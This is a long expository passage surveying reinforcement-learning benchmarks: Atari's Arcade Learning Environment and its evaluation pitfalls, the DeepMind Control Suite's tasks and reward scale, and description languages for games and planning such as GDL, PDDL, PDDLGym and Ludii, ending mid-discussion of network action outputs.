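Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute, which records every sequence of actions and observations it has tried, along with the rewards, in a branching tree. It then replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action that might lead to a better one. In an earlier test under different rules, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

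Their remedy was *sticky actions*, which make the controls unreliable. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The delay is usually short, since the chance that an old action lasts through all four frames of a frame skip is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. This is still enough to spoil a memorised sequence, because the game soon reaches a state that the sequence was not made for. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames.

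| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's score in *Space Invaders* fell to the level of random play. DQN's scores barely changed, so it was not relying on memorised sequences in these games.

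Researchers had already tried other ways to make the games less predictable. DQN's evaluation began each episode with up to 30 frames in which the agent did nothing, so that it started from slightly different positions. But the game is still deterministic after the start, and in *Freeway* the waiting has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones makes the game unpredictable, but it can ruin good play. In *Q\*bert*, where the character hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can send the character over the edge. Under sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before the character reaches the edge, and the release will very probably have taken effect by the time the character lands.

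### More frames, then far fewer

Some researchers raised Atari scores by training for much longer. Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. These included ten that its designers had singled out as especially challenging, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Skiing*. Agent57 learned to adjust its balance between exploring and scoring for each game. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) lists its median score as 1,975% and its training as 90 billion frames. That is 450 times DQN's training and more than 47 years of continuous play, whereas the human tester had practised for two hours. MuZero, another DeepMind agent from the same period, learned a model of each game and planned with it, and had a slightly higher median of 2,041%.

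*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), by Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues, limited its agent to about 100,000 decisions per game. With a frame skip of four, that is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Researchers now call this setting, which uses 26 of the games, *Atari 100k*. The agent, SimPLe, used this play to train a neural network that predicts the next frame and reward. It then practised inside this learned forward model, where gaining experience requires only computing time.

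"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" compared SimPLe with Rainbow, a version of DQN with six later improvements, and found that SimPLe learned faster on nearly all the games. On a few, Rainbow needed more than ten times as much experience to reach the same score. This seemed strong evidence for learning a model of the game.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, doubted it on theoretical grounds. A replay memory already acts as a perfect model of everything the agent has seen, because it returns exactly what happened. If an agent uses a learned model only to generate further experience starting from states it has already visited, the model's errors should make it no better than the memory, and possibly worse.

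Van Hasselt and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in Rainbow's settings, which its designers had chosen for training on 200 million frames. Rainbow normally waits for 20,000 decisions before it starts to learn, which is a fifth of the Atari 100k allowance. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow somewhat for their comparison. Van Hasselt and colleagues had it start learning after 1,600 decisions, update its network after every decision instead of every fourth, and count rewards over 20 steps instead of three before relying on an estimate. With these changes, Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 decisions. After 100,000, its median was about 25% higher, and it scored better on 17 of the 26 games.

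*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) describes another modified Rainbow that beat SimPLe on exactly half the games and lost on the other half. It used far less computation than SimPLe, which took more than three weeks for a full run. The two rebuttals disagree about whether Rainbow was better, but both show that most of SimPLe's reported advantage came from comparing it with a poorly tuned Rainbow, and could be removed without changing Rainbow's algorithm. Van Hasselt and colleagues still expected learned models to help when an agent uses them to look ahead from its current position.

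The dispute also exposed another weakness in the scale, which is that scores depend on the human reference used. The reference for *Assault* is 1,496 in the *Nature* results but 742 in the tables of van Hasselt and colleagues. Using the second figure would raise DQN's 2015 score on that game from 246% to about 604%.

By 2023, an agent called BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") had reached superhuman performance overall on Atari 100k, according to Castro, one of its designers. It had 1/500 as much experience as DQN, and its two-hour limit on each game was about as long as the human tester had for practice. Its designers also trained it for longer to check that they had not merely tuned it to that limit.

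### Five games that predict 57

Few laboratories could afford to test on all 57 games. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that a single run of Rainbow on the full set would have cost about $36,000 at standard cloud prices, and a run of Agent57 about $110,000. Of 17 algorithms with complete results on a public leaderboard, 16 came from Google or DeepMind. Other researchers picked a few games to suit their budget, and the choice of games can change which algorithm looks best.

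Aitchison and colleagues looked for a small set of games whose scores would closely predict an algorithm's median score over all 57. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and took logarithms so that a few enormous scores would not dominate. For each of the roughly 3.8 million ways to choose five games from the 56 with enough data, they fitted a weighted sum of the five scores to predict that median, then tested it on algorithms left out of the fitting. The best set, Atari-5, consists of *Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q\*bert*.

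Its predictions are usually within about 10% of the true median. For Rainbow, the prediction is 225% and the true value is 227%; for Agent57, they are 1,817% and 1,975%. Predictions from the seven games in the 2013 DQN paper are much less accurate, with a typical error of 39%. Even *Name This Game* alone gives a smaller error, at 27%. *Pong* has almost no predictive value because most algorithms reach its maximum score of 21.

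Atari-5 was less accurate on a paper from outside the original data. Its predictions for four algorithms were 13% to 26% too low, and it reversed the order of two. Aitchison and colleagues suspected the paper had used different emulator settings. When they divided each score by Rainbow's, the errors fell below 10%. They therefore recommend comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

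These results raise doubts about the variety of the Atari games, which was one of the original reasons for choosing them. If five games are enough to predict the median score, many of the others add little to it. The five games also account for about 72% of the variation in logarithmic scores across the whole list. The two games whose scores correlate most closely are *Alien* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, maze games with very similar rules.

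However, a correlation between scores does not show that two games require the same skills. The 62 algorithms range from simple linear learners to agents trained for billions of frames, and a much stronger agent will do better in almost every game, which alone would make scores correlate. The method also predicts a median, which hides much of the suite's variety because it gives little weight to unusual games. Atari-5 predicts results poorly in games where rewards are hard to find, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Scores in *Skiing*, which awards the whole score at the end of the run, are negatively correlated with scores in several other games. Algorithms that do well in *Alien*, for example, tend to do badly in *Skiing*.

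### Whether a saturated benchmark is still useful

Agents have achieved superhuman results on ALE with both 90 billion frames and two hours of play, so many researchers now regard it as saturated, with little left to gain. Castro accepts that scores have become difficult to improve but rejects the conclusion that ALE is no longer useful. Few people need a program that plays Atari games. Researchers use the games to develop methods for other problems, so they need to know why an algorithm works and when it will stop working, which high scores have not shown.

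As evidence, Castro notes that apparently minor choices still change the results. DQN's performance depends heavily on how many frames the agent stacks and skips. In 2021, Johan Obando-Ceron and Castro improved DQN significantly just by using a newer procedure to adjust the network's weights. Even how DQN compares with Rainbow, its supposedly superior successor, can vary greatly with the games a researcher includes.

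Many of these choices alter the learning problem. The experimenter's software builds each "Atari state" by processing and stacking images, and clipping changes the rewards. The action space can also vary, because ALE can offer all 18 joystick actions or only those that have distinct effects in a given game, of which *Phoenix* has eight. Two papers may therefore report DQN scores on *Phoenix* for different learning problems.

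Castro recommends that researchers state these choices, tune and test on separate games, and analyse results game by game instead of relying on an average. Castro thinks ALE suits this kind of work because reviewers know the games well, professional designers made them for people to enjoy, and researchers have extended the software in many ways, such as by adding continuous joystick movements.

A surprising score in *Breakout* is easier to interpret than one in a game nobody has seen. But this familiarity also means that researchers have spent more than a decade adjusting their algorithms to the Atari games. Holding some games back for testing is less of a safeguard than it was in 2013, because new algorithms are usually based on DQN or one of its successors, whose settings already reflect years of results on the full list.

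## The DeepMind Control Suite: simulated bodies with a common reward scale

DQN's network has one output for each action. This works for the 18 actions of an Atari joystick, but a robot's motor can apply any force within a range. A programmer could allow each motor only three settings (forward, off and backward), but a simulated human with 21 motors would then have 3²¹ possible actions, more than 10 billion. Researchers therefore developed other algorithms for *continuous control*, in which an action is a list of real numbers, and needed a benchmark to compare them.

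### From MuJoCo to OpenAI Gym

The best-known continuous-control benchmarks run on MuJoCo (short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented in 2012. It represents a body by the angles and speeds of its joints, so a shin cannot drift away from its thigh, and it is fast even when the body touches the ground. At each moment, the engine works out how the motors, gravity and contacts accelerate each joint. It then moves time forward by a small step *h*, usually with this rule:

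new speed = speed + *h* × acceleration

new position = position + *h* × new speed

If a joint turns at 1 radian per second and accelerates at 5 radians per second squared, a simulation step of 0.01 seconds raises its speed to 1.05 radians per second and turns it by 0.0105 radians. Shorter steps make the simulation more stable but take more computation.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, complained that the field had no "commonly adopted benchmark", which made progress hard to measure. Earlier collections mostly contained simple problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Their own benchmark, rllab, had 31 tasks:

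- five classic balancing and swinging problems;
- seven locomotion tasks, in which a body has to move forward as fast as possible;
- 15 versions of the classic problems with missing speed readings, noisy sensors or changing physics;
- four tasks that combine movement with a larger goal, such as getting through a maze.

Duan and colleagues compared eight algorithms. One of the strongest was TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. Another, DDPG, adapts DQN to continuous actions by training a *critic* network that estimates the value of an action and an *actor* network that learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Agents trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, tended to earn some quick reward by jumping forward and falling over instead of learning to walk. No algorithm scored anything in the mazes.

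The rllab scores had no common scale. TRPO averaged 1,914 on Half-Cheetah, the second-best result there, but only 96 on Swimmer, where no algorithm did better. An average over the two tasks would mostly reflect the Half-Cheetah score.

OpenAI Gym was released the same year with a similar set of MuJoCo bodies, and researchers soon settled on those. In January 2018, *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepMind's alternative and described Gym's tasks as "the de-facto benchmark in continuous RL". The new suite had a counterpart for every body in Gym except a four-legged "ant", though counterparts such as the two suites' one-legged Hoppers are not identical.

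### Domains and tasks

The suite separates *domains* from *tasks*. A domain is a physical model, and a task adds a goal and a range of starting positions. In the cart-pole domain, for example, the pole starts near the upright position in the balance task and hangs down in the swing-up task. The first release had 28 benchmark tasks in 14 domains. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) added more domains, including a four-legged robot and a realistic dog. The table lists some domains, from simplest to most complex.

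| Domain | Numbers in an action | Numbers in an observation | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 3 | Swing a pole up and keep it there |
| Cart-pole | 1 | 5 | Balance a pole by pushing a cart |
| Finger | 2 | 12 | Spin or turn a hinged object |
| Cheetah | 6 | 17 | Run |
| Walker | 6 | 24 | Stand, walk or run on two legs |
| Humanoid | 21 | 67 | Stand, walk or run in three dimensions |
| Dog | 38 | 223 | Stand, walk, trot or run |

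Each number in an action lies between −1 and 1 and controls one motor. By default, the observation contains positions, speeds and sometimes touch readings. In all the benchmark tasks, these are enough to recover the full state, so the agent does not need memory. A researcher can replace the readings with camera images or supply both. Running the same task once with readings alone and once with images alone shows how much harder it is to learn from images.

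Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the agent does. A humanoid that falls over stays in the episode until time runs out, and earns little unless it gets up. In Gymnasium's terms, these episodes end by truncation, so the algorithm should treat the task as continuing after the last step. Tassa and colleagues also varied the starting state between episodes to prevent agents from memorising a sequence of actions, as the Brute had done in Atari games.

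### How the rewards work

The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return over a 1,000-step episode is 1,000. Most reward functions use a helper called `tolerance`, which takes a measurement, such as speed or height, and a target range. It returns 1 if the measurement is inside the range. Outside the range, the value falls with distance at a rate set by a margin. If the margin is 0, the value drops straight to 0.

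The cheetah has the simplest example of a gradual reward. If *v* is its forward speed in metres per second, the reward is

*r*(*v*) = max(0, min(*v*/10, 1))

This is equivalent to a `tolerance` function with a target range of 10 m/s or more and a reward that falls linearly to 0 over a margin of 10 m/s. At 7 m/s, the cheetah is 3 m/s short of the target, or three tenths of the margin, so its reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Suppose it speeds up steadily from 0 to 8 m/s over the first 100 steps and then holds that speed. Its reward averages 0.4 per step over those 100 steps and is 0.8 on each of the remaining 900, for a return of 100 × 0.4 + 900 × 0.8 = 760.

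Other tasks combine several terms. Walker's running task, for instance, rewards an upright torso, sufficient height and forward speed. The designers can average or multiply such terms and still keep the result between 0 and 1, but the choice affects what the agent learns. If an agent stands still and gets 0.9 for posture and 0 for speed, a product gives it 0 per step, while an average gives it 0.45, or 450 points over a 1,000-step episode.

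The common scale solves the problem that rllab had. No single task can dominate an average, as *Video Pinball* nearly did for DQN, and the scores need no human reference. But equal scores on different tasks do not mean equal skill, since a score of 500 means that the cheetah averaged about 5 m/s in one task and that the pole was within 30 degrees of vertical half the time in the pendulum task.

The best achievable score also varies between tasks and is usually unknown. The acrobot, for example, is a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. In 2018, Tassa and colleagues suggested that an agent scoring just under 600 on it was probably close to the limit, because swinging up takes so long. In 2020 they wrote that any score below 800 is certainly sub-optimal, which conflicts with their earlier estimate for the acrobot.

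### Testing the tasks with learning algorithms

It is easy to write a control task that is impossible, or that an agent can solve by cheating. Simulated physics also has errors, which learning agents are good at finding and exploiting. Atari's games had gone through more than ten person-years of testing, but people cannot test most of the Control Suite's bodies by playing with them, because they have too many joints to control at once.

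Tassa and colleagues therefore ran several learning algorithms on every task. They revised each task until the physics was stable and at least one agent solved it in the intended way. They put tasks that no agent could solve in a separate set, outside the benchmark.

This made the tasks reliable, but the suite lost the independence that Bellemare and colleagues had wanted from Atari games. The test algorithms included DDPG, whose lead author, Timothy Lillicrap, also helped design the suite. Researchers at one company thus chose tasks that their own kind of algorithm could solve, and would have left out a task that required a very different method.

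### The first results

The 2018 paper reports results for A3C, DDPG and D4PG. A3C runs many copies of an agent in parallel (32 here) and combines what they learn. D4PG extends DDPG with 32 parallel actors and a critic that predicts the distribution of returns instead of only their average. Each algorithm used the same settings on all 28 tasks. The table shows average returns after 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes. The last row averages the paper's scores over all the tasks.

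| Task | A3C | DDPG | D4PG | D4PG from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance | 952 | 917 | 967 | 993 |
| Cheetah | 214 | 843 | 737 | 524 |
| Walker, walk | 311 | 976 | 983 | 968 |
| Fish, swim to a target | 81 | 493 | 844 | 72 |
| Manipulator, bring a ball | 0.4 | 0.6 | 896 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid, walk | 2 | 654 | 931 | 3 |
| Humanoid, run | 1 | 168 | 464 | 1 |
| Mean of 28 tasks | 209 | 641 | 830 | 571 |

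D4PG scored above 800 on 21 of the 28 tasks, so existing methods could already do well on most of the suite when it was released. This was expected, because tasks had to be solvable to be included. Much of the later research has tried to reach the same scores with far less experience, as work on Atari 100k does.

Learning from images barely changed D4PG's scores for standing and walking with the walker, but its running score fell from 840 to 567, and it failed completely on the humanoid. Some failures were due to the camera view rather than the algorithm. Tassa and colleagues noted that in the fish and swimmer tasks, it is hard to position a camera so that it shows both the target and the details of the body.

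### A standard that cost money

MuJoCo was commercial software when DeepMind released the Control Suite. Todorov's company, Roboti, sold licences, though students could get one free. DeepMind's code for the Control Suite was public, but running it required a MuJoCo licence, as did checking published results on Gym's MuJoCo tasks. DeepMind bought the engine in October 2021 and made it free, then published its source code in May 2022.

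The fee presumably kept out some researchers with small budgets, but Gym's versions of the tasks were already standard almost four years before MuJoCo became free. Researchers who chose MuJoCo also had a free alternative in the Bullet engine, which was popular at the time.

Researchers can now also run many of the suite's tasks on graphics processors, using a new implementation in the MuJoCo Playground collection. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses 20 of these tasks and treats them as a separate benchmark from the original CPU versions.

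### Learning from images and planning with world models

The suite became a common test for agents that learn from camera images. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes DrQ-v2, a 2021 method, as the de facto standard in this area. DrQ-v2 is a version of DDPG that shifts each training image by a small random amount so that the network does not learn to rely on exact pixel positions. Many later methods copied its network with few changes. Kim and colleagues argue that this network is unstable, and their redesign does better on the suite and on two sets of robot-hand and robot-arm tasks.

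Other methods learn a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, as SimPLe did for Atari. DreamerV3 compresses each observation into a short code, learns to predict how the code will change, and trains its policy on the predictions. TD-MPC2 learns a similar model but also uses it to plan while the agent acts.

The planning works by trial and error inside the model. The agent proposes many short sequences of actions and predicts the return of each, adding the rewards along the way to an estimate of what comes after. It then gives each sequence a weight proportional to

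exp(predicted return / temperature)

where the temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the agent favours the best sequences. With a temperature of 1, a sequence with a predicted return of 10 gets *e* ≈ 2.7 times the weight of one with a return of 9. The agent proposes new sequences close to the weighted average, repeats this several times, and carries out only the first action before planning again.

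All this takes time, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly. In *Fast World Planner*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to suggest better starting sequences, and report higher scores than earlier planners while using half as many rounds of refinement. They illustrate the problem with the dog's running task, where an agent that imitates its planner still depends heavily on the number of rounds.

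### Which tasks are still difficult

Recent papers often skip the suite's simpler tasks. Kim and colleagues leave out an "easy" group and divide the rest into 11 medium tasks and seven hard ones. The hard ones are the dog's four tasks (stand, walk, trot and run) and the humanoid's three (stand, walk and run). *WarpSAC* (2026) reports results only for these seven, omitting tasks such as cart-pole and pendulum. In *Beyond Isolation* (2026), Zhao, Ma and colleagues looked for tasks that are still challenging and kept only two from the suite, the dog and humanoid running tasks.

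Zhao and colleagues began with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. They tested three published improvements: a more stable network, features learned by predicting the next state, and a replay memory that favours informative records. They also tried all three at once, and then a version called ROSER in which they adjusted the parts to work together. The agents learned from joint readings for a million steps (1,000 episodes).

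| Task | SAC | SAC with stable network | All three improvements | ROSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, run | 49 | 558 | 229 | 632 |
| Humanoid, run | 119 | 171 | 406 | 380 |

Adding the other two improvements to the stable network cut the dog's score by more than half but more than doubled the humanoid's. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. ROSER scored slightly lower on the humanoid, but the difference is within the margin of error. Algorithms have also become much more efficient on the humanoid task. In 2018, D4PG used 100 times as much experience to reach a score of 464.

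Results on the simpler bodies predict results on the dog poorly. In *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), one method scores 819 on the cheetah but only 19 on the dog's running task. On the dog's walking task, the same method averages 172, while another averages 887.

The hard tasks are still far from solved when agents learn from images. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) compares six methods after the same 1,000 episodes of experience. The best scores are 90 for the dog's run, 15 for the humanoid's walk and 3 for the humanoid's run. The best score for the humanoid's run rises to 67 with three times as much experience. Kim and colleagues also found that no method fully solved the hard group from images, and they think progress will need better algorithms as well as better networks.

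Easy tasks still have some uses. *FlashSAC* (2026) keeps versions of cart-pole and pendulum to test exploration, using *sparse* rewards, where the agent gets nothing until it reaches the goal. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes 25 suite tasks, many of them simple, and measures how many steps algorithms take to reach a set score. It studies on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and so usually need more of it. Two methods that both end up balancing the pole perfectly can still differ in how many steps they need.

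Researchers choose tasks to suit the subject of their paper, so an average "Control Suite score" means little without a list of the tasks it covers. Almost any modern method that learns from joint readings would have a high average over all 28 original tasks, but after the same amount of training, an average over the dog and humanoid tasks could be anywhere from near zero to several hundred.

### What the suite tests and what it leaves out

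The tasks test whether an algorithm can learn to coordinate many motors, keep a body balanced and build up momentum. The pendulum's motor, for example, has a sixth of the strength needed to lift the pole from horizontal, so the agent has to swing the pole back and forth to raise it. Some tasks also test exploration and, when the agent observes through a camera, vision.

The suite's tasks do not test much long-term planning, because most of them reward the agent at every step according to how well it is doing. They also require little memory. In one version of the point-mass task, the effect of the controls changes randomly in each episode, so an agent has to remember what its earlier actions did, but Tassa and colleagues left that version out of the benchmark. The rewards don't require natural movement either, so the humanoid can get full reward for running backwards or sideways.

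An agent usually trains and is tested on the same body with the same goal, and only the starting state and sometimes the position of a target vary. Tassa and colleagues deliberately left out harder kinds of manipulation and movement over rough ground. These would require an agent to cope with a range of models and tasks, and they wanted the suite to be a simple starting point.

Researchers usually fill the gaps with other benchmarks. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) takes 39 of its 103 tasks from the suite and the rest from three collections that involve robot arms or simulated muscles. In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026), Lyu, Lin and colleagues combine the suite with the older MuJoCo tasks and HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a humanoid robot, and call all three standard. To show that their planner works outside simulation, Kong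 and colleagues had to train it on a model of a commercial four-legged robot that the suite does not include.

DeepMind's software package containing the suite also includes tools for making new tasks. Users can build creatures with any number of legs from a short Python program, put them in mazes or corridors, and vary their bodies between episodes. But Tassa and colleagues kept the suite separate from these tools and asked users not to modify its domains, so that results would stay comparable. Users have not always followed this request. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* includes among its 39 tasks a reaching arm with three links instead of the original two.

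## Languages for board games and planning problems: GDL, PDDL and Ludii

When Naddaf argued for emulated Atari games, the main alternatives were the formal languages used in general game playing and automated planning. Researchers in both fields hold competitions in which a program receives a complete description of a problem it has never seen. They have written benchmarks in description languages since the late 1990s, mainly to compare programs that search and reason rather than programs that learn by trial and error.

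### GDL: game rules written in logic

The Game Description Language (GDL), developed at Stanford University, represents a game as a set of logical rules. A state is a list of facts, such as which cells are blank and whose turn it is. The rules determine which moves are legal, which facts hold after a move, when the game ends and how many points (0 to 100) each player gets. Here is part of tic-tac-toe in a simplified notation, where `<=` means "if", `&` means "and", and single capital letters are variables:

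```
init(cell(1, 1, blank))             // and eight more cells
init(control(white))                // white moves first

legal(P, mark(R, C))  <=  true(control(P)) & true(cell(R, C, blank))
legal(black, noop)    <=  true(control(white))

next(cell(R, C, x))   <=  does(white, mark(R, C))
next(cell(R, C, M))   <=  true(cell(R, C, M)) & distinct(M, blank)
next(control(black))  <=  true(control(white))

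goal(white, 100)      <=  line(x)
```

The first `legal` rule lets player P mark the cell in row R and column C if it is P's turn and the cell is blank. In GDL all players act at every step, so the waiting player needs a move that does nothing, `noop`. The second `next` rule keeps existing marks on the board, which does not happen by default in GDL. The game description also has to define `line` in terms of rows, columns and diagonals, because the language has no built-in concept of a board or a line.

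Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, put the length of a GDL description at under 50 lines for tic-tac-toe and several hundred for chess or checkers. Stephenson, Piette and colleagues (2019), who were developing the rival language Ludii, wrote in *Ludii as a Competition Platform* that even the simplest games can take hundreds or thousands of lines, but tic-tac-toe is a counterexample. They argued more persuasively that changing the size of a board often means editing many lines, that Go takes a very long time to describe, and that chess requires so much computation that it is unplayable.

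GDL is slow partly because it has no arithmetic or loops, according to *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019). This gives some support to Naddaf's judgement that describing an arcade game in such a language would be impractical.

### The General Game Playing competition

Stanford's logic group started the International General Game Playing Competition in 2005. A central server sends each program the rules of a game in GDL, the role it will play and the time limits. The program then has time to prepare, which published accounts put at anywhere from 30 seconds to ten minutes, and typically 5 to 30 seconds for each move. Many of the games are variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once, so stored knowledge of the standard game is of limited use.

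The competition tests whether a program can quickly work out how to play well from the rules alone. ALE tests almost the opposite ability, because its learning agents get no rules but can practise for millions of frames.

Search suits the competition because a GDL description immediately provides a forward model. A program can apply the `legal` rules to find its possible moves and the `next` rules to see where each one leads. It still needs a way to judge positions in the middle of a game. Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, used rules of thumb, such as preferring positions that leave the opponent few moves, and played practice games during the preparation time to decide how to weight them.

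This method failed in the 2006 final. The game was a variant of checkers with forced moves, and Cluneplayer had given a high weight to restricting its opponent. The best way it could find was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually without being able to recapture.

Genesereth and Björnsson attribute the biggest improvement in the field to Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes UCT from the first ALE experiments. UCT judges positions by random play, so it needs no prior knowledge of what makes a position good. Björnsson's program, CadiaPlayer, used UCT to win the competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) reports that every winner from 2007 onwards used a version of UCT except the most recent, WoodStock, which used constraint satisfaction.

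Logical inference can speed up the search. A program can compile the rules into more efficient code, or discover that a game consists of independent parts and search each part separately. If a game combines two smaller games with 9 and 7 available moves, a program that searches them together has 9 × 7 = 63 combinations to consider at each step. By 2013, no competitor had found and separately searched independent parts effectively.

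Learning from experience is much harder to do in a few minutes of preparation. Participation was also modest, with about 10 to 15 programs a year up to 2013. Genesereth and Björnsson acknowledged that year that the technology was not widely used outside general game playing.

### PDDL and the planning competition

Planning researchers have their own standard, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A PDDL benchmark has one *domain* file, which contains the rules, and several *problem* files, which each list some objects, a starting state and a goal. The rules take the form of *operators*. In a domain where a robot hand stacks blocks, one operator looks like this:

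```
(:action pick-up
    :parameters (?x - block)
    :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
    :effect (and (holding ?x)
                 (not (clear ?x))
                 (not (ontable ?x))
                 (not (handempty))))
```

The hand can pick up block `?x` if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and those three facts are no longer true. The same domain file works for three blocks or 300, so an organiser can make a harder test by writing a new problem file.

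A planner reads both files and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Classical planning problems have no opponent and no randomness, and the planner knows the exact effect of every action. The competition therefore tests how well a program can use a correct model, whereas an RL agent usually has to learn the effects of its actions by trying them.

*The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford et al., 2024) describes seven new classical domains, including Rubik's Cube and fitting a quantum algorithm onto real hardware. Planners had up to 30 minutes per problem, or five in the division that rewarded speed. The classical track received 65 entries from 23 teams. A track in which programs learned about a domain and then solved new problems from it had six entries. The track for probabilistic planning and reinforcement learning, which uses a different language,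 RDDL, had four. Organizers scheduled another competition for May and June 2026, so this research community remains active, but few of the entrants work on reinforcement learning.

### PDDLGym

Silver and Chitnis (2020), in *PDDLGym*, tried to connect the planning and reinforcement learning communities with a Python library that turns PDDL files into Gym environments. A planner normally uses a PDDL file as its model of the world. PDDLGym makes the file part of the environment, where the `step` function uses it to update the state. The agent sees the goal and all the facts that are currently true, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

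The library came with 20 domains. Each has a test version with the same rules but different problems, so a researcher can check whether an agent can handle problems it did not train on. On a laptop, an agent acting at random took about 18,600 steps per second in the fastest domain, 155 in the puzzle game Sokoban and 97 in the slowest. Sokoban and the slowest domain are far slower than ALE.

Defining the action space took more care. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, a typical PDDL operator for moving has four parameters: the player, the current cell, the next cell and the direction. With one player and 20 cells, there are 1 × 20 × 20 × 4 = 1,600 ways to fill them in. But the player has only four choices, because the current position and the direction determine the next cell. PDDL does not distinguish parameters that the agent chooses from those that follow from the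 state.

Silver and Chitnis solve this by having the PDDL author add a short condition to each operator to name its free parameters. They consider this a mild requirement, since RL researchers define action spaces all the time, but an existing PDDL file can't be used unchanged. The number of actions can also change from one problem to the next. Five blocks give five possible `pick-up` actions and ten give ten, so a network with one output per action would not fit both.

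*pyRDDLGym* (2022) describes a similar tool for RDDL. Its developers hope that separating problem design from programming will make it possible to build a verified benchmark for both RL and planning.

### Ludii: short rules and a large library

Ludii's designers prioritized short game descriptions. These consist of *ludemes*, units of game-related information such as a square board, a line of three pieces or a move to an empty cell. A GDL description has to define these concepts in logic in every file, whereas a Ludii description refers to them by name. Ludii can also describe games that basic GDL cannot, including games with hidden information.

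Ludii's library has grown from just over 500 games in January 2021 to more than 1,400. In their research agenda, Soemers and colleagues say they think the accessible language explains much of this growth, and note that some contributors are game designers with little or no programming experience. This is good evidence that a well-designed description language can attract people to write games, but it doesn't show that RL researchers want to use those games.

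Ludii's descriptions are short because most of their meaning is in Ludii's Java code. VGDL, a language for arcade games, takes a similar approach. A person who knows what "line" means can read a Ludii game's rules easily, but a program that analyses only the text gets much less information than it would from a GDL description. This is a problem when training a neural network on the games.

### Why a network needs a list of actions

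The usual model for deep RL in board games is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its network takes a position *s* and produces an estimate of who will win, called the value, and a probability for each move, called the policy. To calculate the policy, it first computes a number *L*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* that could ever occur in the game. It then converts the numbers for the currently legal actions into probabilities:

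*P*(*s*, *a*) = exp(*L*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*L*(*s*, *a′*)), summed over the legal actions *a′*

Suppose three cells are still empty in tic-tac-toe and the network's outputs for them are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network also has outputs for the six occupied cells, but the program ignores them.

AlphaZero uses these probabilities to guide a tree search, which repeatedly follows the action with the highest value of

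*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the average result of the action so far, *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*, *a*) count visits to the position and the action, and *c* is a constant. As in UCT, the second term encourages the search to try actions it has rarely tried, but it also favours those the network recommends. After the search, training adjusts the policy towards the share of visits each action received.

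The programmer has to fix the number of the neural network's outputs before training begins. This is easy for DQN in ALE because all the games can share the same joystick actions. For the same reason, MuZero could use identical input and output shapes for 57 Atari games, but its designers had to choose the shapes by hand for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero required the same manual work, and *Learning to Play* calls it less general in this respect than programs that generate their inputs and outputs from a description of the rules.

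With GDL, a program can generate the outputs automatically, because every rule that affects them is available as logic. In the tic-tac-toe rules above, the initial facts contain only rows and columns 1 to 3, and no `next` rule introduces any others. A program can therefore substitute every possible value into `mark(R, C)` and find nine moves, plus `noop`.

Hex is a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of a board. The rule for a move in Ludii is the same as in tic-tac-toe:

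```
(play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))
```

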